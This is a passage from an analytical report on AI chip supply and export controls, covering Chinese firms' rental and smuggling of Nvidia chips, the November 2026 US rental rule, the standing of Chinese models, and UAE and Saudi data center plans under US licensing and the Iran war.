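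Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad is good evidence that China is short of chips rather than power. They put work in Malaysia and Japan, where electricity is no easier to get than at home, because they could use Nvidia's chips there. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

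Companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China. Training requires fast connections between the chips, which can all be in one building in Malaysia, while the engineers can be anywhere. Carnegie says Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

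Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is an upper bound rather than a likely value, because it assumes that Chinese customers could be using a large part of American cloud companies' capacity.

The American rule of November 2026 sets a low limit for these rentals. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or around 760 H100s, which would draw only 1.3 megawatts at the site. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have about 50 times that performance. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Some recommendation systems for shopping and social media are exempt.

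Companies anticipated this. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Chinese firms were trying to rent more capacity shortly before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

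The rule could hurt Chinese AI developers considerably. Based on earlier trends, IFP expected China's rented computing to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, nearly a third of the country's total. 정 reports that Zhipu was already struggling to develop its next model. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to over a year if it loses access to foreign chips.

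Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two simulations. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

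Estimates of chip smuggling depend most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch considers rates from 10 to 80 percent, and there isn't enough evidence from known cases to determine which is right. Smuggling may also become harder. 정 reports that the US is increasing its overseas export control officers from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and wants 65 by the end of 2027.

### Why Chinese models are still close behind

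China's models aren't far behind the best closed models, despite its limited chip supply. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while companies offer closed models only through their own services. The gap can be larger for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

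One explanation is that the leading Chinese models don't rely on Chinese chips alone. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Kimi K3, drew American officials' attention to Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rented legally. IFP estimates that rented and smuggled American chips provide 46 percent of Chinese companies' computing power. Kimi's success is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in the export controls than of chips being unimportant.

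Chinese companies can also train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. This takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Patel thinks distillation will get harder as American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a comparison of public models understates their lead.

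A company can train one strong model with a small share of a country's chips, but it needs many more to serve millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents. Patel said in March that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 10 GW by the end of 2027. All the AI chips inside China at the end of 2026 probably need less than 10 GW. A chip shortage can therefore limit how much Chinese companies earn from AI and how widely people use their models, even if their best model is only three months behind.

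Research on algorithms gives another reason to doubt that chip supply alone determines AI progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the published experiments behind each one had used. About half would still have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concluded that limits on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

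The result for China is probably right, since its companies have millions of H100-equivalents rather than eight. But losing half of the improvements would be a substantial loss for someone with only eight chips. The study also leaves out failed experiments, most later tests on larger models, and methods used after a model's initial training. The number of chips needed to develop an improvement is also growing. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, which is still within reach of a large Chinese company.

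The gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival can still use ten times as much computing for training. Chinese researchers can therefore keep up in ideas while their companies lack enough chips to use them on a large scale.

### When China could outproduce the West

Patel thinks that when China will make more AI chips than the United States and its allies depends on how quickly AI becomes profitable, and he doesn't give a year. If AI earns high returns soon, American companies will reinvest them in more computing and pull further ahead. If returns are middling, the US may have spent heavily for little gain, while China has time to build a complete supply chain of its own. He is "quite bullish" that China will scale up its chipmaking tools over the next five to ten years,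 and sees no reason it couldn't largely catch up by 2035 if AI progresses slowly.

The production forecasts suggest that China is unlikely to overtake before 2030, when even Epoch's optimistic case leaves Huawei far behind. After that, the outcome depends on EUV machines, stacked processors and HBM, and no one can forecast these well ten years ahead.

The controls may also speed up the change they are meant to delay. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a brokerage report predicting that the rental rule will lead top Chinese developers to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. These developers' orders will pay for new plants, and their engineers will improve the software. But demand for Huawei's chips already exceeds what it can make, so extra demand can't increase output much until CXMT and SMIC expand. If they do, China's spare electricity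 will become an advantage, because it could power large numbers of inefficient chips while American companies are still looking for generators.

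## The Gulf states, cheap energy and licensed chips

China has plenty of electricity and makes some AI chips of its own. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have energy and money but no AI chip industry, so how much computing they can install depends on what the US government lets them buy. Both countries have announced very large data centers. The first big one, in Abu Dhabi, wasn't yet running in December 2026, though its buildings were finished.

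### The planned campuses

Donald Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus's first gigawatt the largest such project outside the United States. That first gigawatt, named Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, leads the consortium building the campus, and the partners plan to use nuclear, solar and gas power.

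Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's state investment fund backs. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* reports that Humain's plans include about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. The law firm Steptoe describes Hexagon, a large data center for the Saudi government.

| Project | Announced size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, for OpenAI | 1 GW | Buildings for the first 200 MW finished (December 2026) |
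| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Planned |
| Humain's data center for xAI | About 0.5 GW | Announced |
| Humain's AMD systems | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Announced |
| Hexagon, Saudi Arabia | 0.48 GW | In development |

CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the announced AI data center capacity of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8 to 10 GW. EPRI expected AI data centers worldwide to pass 100 GW by 2030, so the three countries would have less than a tenth of global capacity even if they built everything.

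In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase would open before the end of the year. In December, about 19 months after the ground-breaking, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete and that crews were starting to test them. Abilene had 200 MW of IT capacity running within 23 months of the start of land clearing. G42 has therefore kept roughly the same pace as a good American project, despite building during a war.

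### Gulf energy is plentiful but not especially cheap

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, which implies national demand of around 20 GW. In the United States, 5 GW would be about 1 percent of average use. The UAE has a lot of energy for its population, but it would probably have to build many new power plants for this campus alone.

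Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites Amelia Michael of GovAI, a research organization, who notes that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. She also mentions environmental challenges and a small local workforce.

A discount on electricity wouldn't save much anyway, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. If power were 2 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, a site running a gigawatt of IT capacity would save about $250 million a year, about as much as it would lose if its chips arrived nine days late.

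A more valuable advantage is that a Gulf government can promise gigawatts to one site without making it wait behind hundreds of other applicants. This could matter a lot by 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to run out of spare capacity.

### How American permission changed

The Biden administration extended its chip controls to the Gulf in 2023. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the administration also supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a board seat after G42 removed Huawei equipment, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

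In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first tier could buy unlimited chips, those in the second could buy up to a cap, and those in the third could buy none. The UAE was in the second tier, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it wouldn't enforce the rule, two days before the two governments announced their AI agreement. The staff report says this allowed the UAE three or four times as many chips as before. The announcement removed only the cap, so exporters still needed licenses under the older controls. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the administration told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned to replace the rule.

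The May 2025 agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, and the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The first licenses for G42 and Humain came six months later and covered far fewer chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS would monitor them, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

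G42 also offered to let American officials watch how people use its computers. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system for this. But after a March meeting, the department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

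In July 2026, BIS let selected buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names them:

| Buyer | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies | No expiry date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No expiry date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Until April 6, 2027 |
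| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Still needs licenses, but BIS will review them favorably |
| Everyone else | Needs a license, or can apply to join the list |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips the approved buyers can import. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again, but the rule doesn't define the phrase. TNW reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, so some American investment presumably isn't enough.

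Saudi Arabia didn't get the same treatment as the UAE, and Humain still needs a license for each purchase. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends the policy to other Gulf countries.

### What the power could run and what the licenses allow

A GB300 GPU draws up to 1,400 watts. Epoch AI's ratios imply that it needs about 2.4 kilowatts of IT capacity and 3.4 kilowatts at the site. The license figures are ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs and a processor. The table includes both readings and treats the campus's 5 GW as IT capacity.

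| Permission or plan | GPUs | IT capacity | Power at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 license for each company | 35,000 | 0.09 GW | 0.12 GW |
| The same license, if each GB300 has two GPUs | 70,000 | 0.17 GW | 0.24 GW |
| One year's limit in the May 2025 agreement | 500,000 | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Humain's planned Nvidia GPUs | 600,000 | 1.5 GW | 2.1 GW |
| Enough to fill the Abu Dhabi campus | About 2 million | 5 GW | 7 GW |

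The two-GPU reading fits G42's plans better. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, and 70,000 GPUs would use nearly all of that capacity. If this reading is right, G42 had permission for those chips more than a year before it had buildings for them, so construction was the tighter limit on the first 200 MW.

The license would have covered only about a sixth of Stargate UAE and 3 percent of the whole campus. The July rule removed that limit for G42, but only for nine months. A company planning several gigawatts of capacity has to commit to land, generators and buildings years ahead, which is risky if it may lose access to chips in April. G42 would also need about four years to fill the campus at 500,000 GPUs a year, and those 500,000 GPUs are more than 8 percent of the chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in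 2026.

Humain is in a weaker position. Its license covers 6 to 12 percent of the Nvidia GPUs it plans to install, or 17 to 34 percent of the number the xAI data center alone could hold. More Saudi power plants wouldn't help until the US government approves more chips.

Few reports give the number of chips that have reached the Gulf. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an August deployment that would use about 0.04 GW of IT capacity if the chips draw as much power as GB300s. Aleria isn't on the July list, so it probably needed a license of its own.

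### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran attacked targets across the Gulf. CSIS reports that drones hit three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, disrupting banking and payments. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region. The three data centers were ordinary cloud sites, but Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

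Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70 percent. American prices stayed stable because US export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more American gas.

Epoch AI argued in April that even a long closure was unlikely to stop AI chip production. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's total, but that cost only $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its plants. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers, but chipmakers can outbid most other users for it. The prediction has held up so far, since TSMC's revenue grew 30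 percent between the first and third quarters.

Higher electricity prices threatened planned data centers outside the Gulf more than those already running. An owner who has already bought the chips will keep them on even if electricity becomes much more expensive. But Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could stop some new projects in Europe and Asia, though American sites might eventually do the work instead.

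Epoch AI judged that losing Gulf investment could matter more than damage to Gulf data centers. Gulf investors have reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, and much of that money comes from their governments' oil and gas revenue. But they invest only tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide AI spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Losing all the Gulf money would hurt companies that rely on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, more than Google or Microsoft.

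In late May the strait was still closed and investors were pausing decisions on Gulf AI projects, according to TNW's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. The World Economic Forum (2026) had said in April that money might shift toward places that are safer and easier to insure. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) thought reports of the end of the region's AI ambitions were misguided. The asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

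G42's progress since then supports Soliman's view for the first phase of one campus. It is weaker evidence about later phases, because G42 had already committed much of the money for the first-phase buildings when the war began. A board that approves a new site now has to insure it against missiles. It also has to consider the risk to the undersea cables that would connect the site to foreign customers, which run through Hormuz and the Red Sea.

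The war also helped the UAE get chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July rule, cited the country's support for the American campaign against Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, had approached the White House directly after the war began.

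### The arguments over building there

Supporters of Gulf data centers want more of the world's computing to run on American technology. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that if Washington codifies its security standards, emerging markets will have a reason to choose American chips over Chinese ones. Competition from Chinese chips was weak in 2026 because Huawei couldn't make enough even for China. It could become more serious by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

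The Gulf's money is a better argument for the chip licenses. The UAE says it will invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and part of that could pay for American data centers. But in a chip shortage, extra money mostly helps one buyer outbid another, and the largest cloud companies can already pay for what they need.

Opponents of the exports worry most about China. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment. The assessment found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles, which G42 called "false and defamatory". Smuggling tens of thousands of chips out of a monitored campus would be hard to hide. China would more likely use the chips remotely, though the November 2026 rule on rented computing now restricts this.

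Democrats in Congress have also asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon that bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency business months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied any connection, and no investigation has found improper conduct.

Physical security is harder to fix with license conditions. Before the war, Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis warned that drones made the Gulf a dangerous place for critical AI data centers, as Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a full 5 GW campus would put $250 billion of equipment within range of Iranian missiles. Winter-Levy also objects that concentrating American computing there creates a strategic vulnerability. Washington can refuse to renew G42's permission, but it would have much less control over chips already in Abu Dhabi.

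### What the licenses moved

The November licenses covered 70,000 to 140,000 GPUs, about 1 to 2 percent of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026. Other buyers would have bought those chips, and TSMC found that the big American cloud companies had sites ready for more. The licenses therefore probably added almost nothing to the world's computing capacity that year. They shifted some of that capacity to Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, under the ownership of G42 and Humain, although OpenAI and xAI will be the main users of the two largest announced sites.

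Gulf money and American diplomacy explain the move better than cheap energy does, since power costs more in the UAE than in the United States. If G42 sells a majority stake to keep its access, the chips will stay in Abu Dhabi under American ownership.

A license could have a larger effect from about 2028, if chips become easier to get and American sites run short of power. A finished building in Abu Dhabi with its own electricity could then run chips that would otherwise sit in storage. But G42's exemption is due to end in April 2027, and Humain has none.
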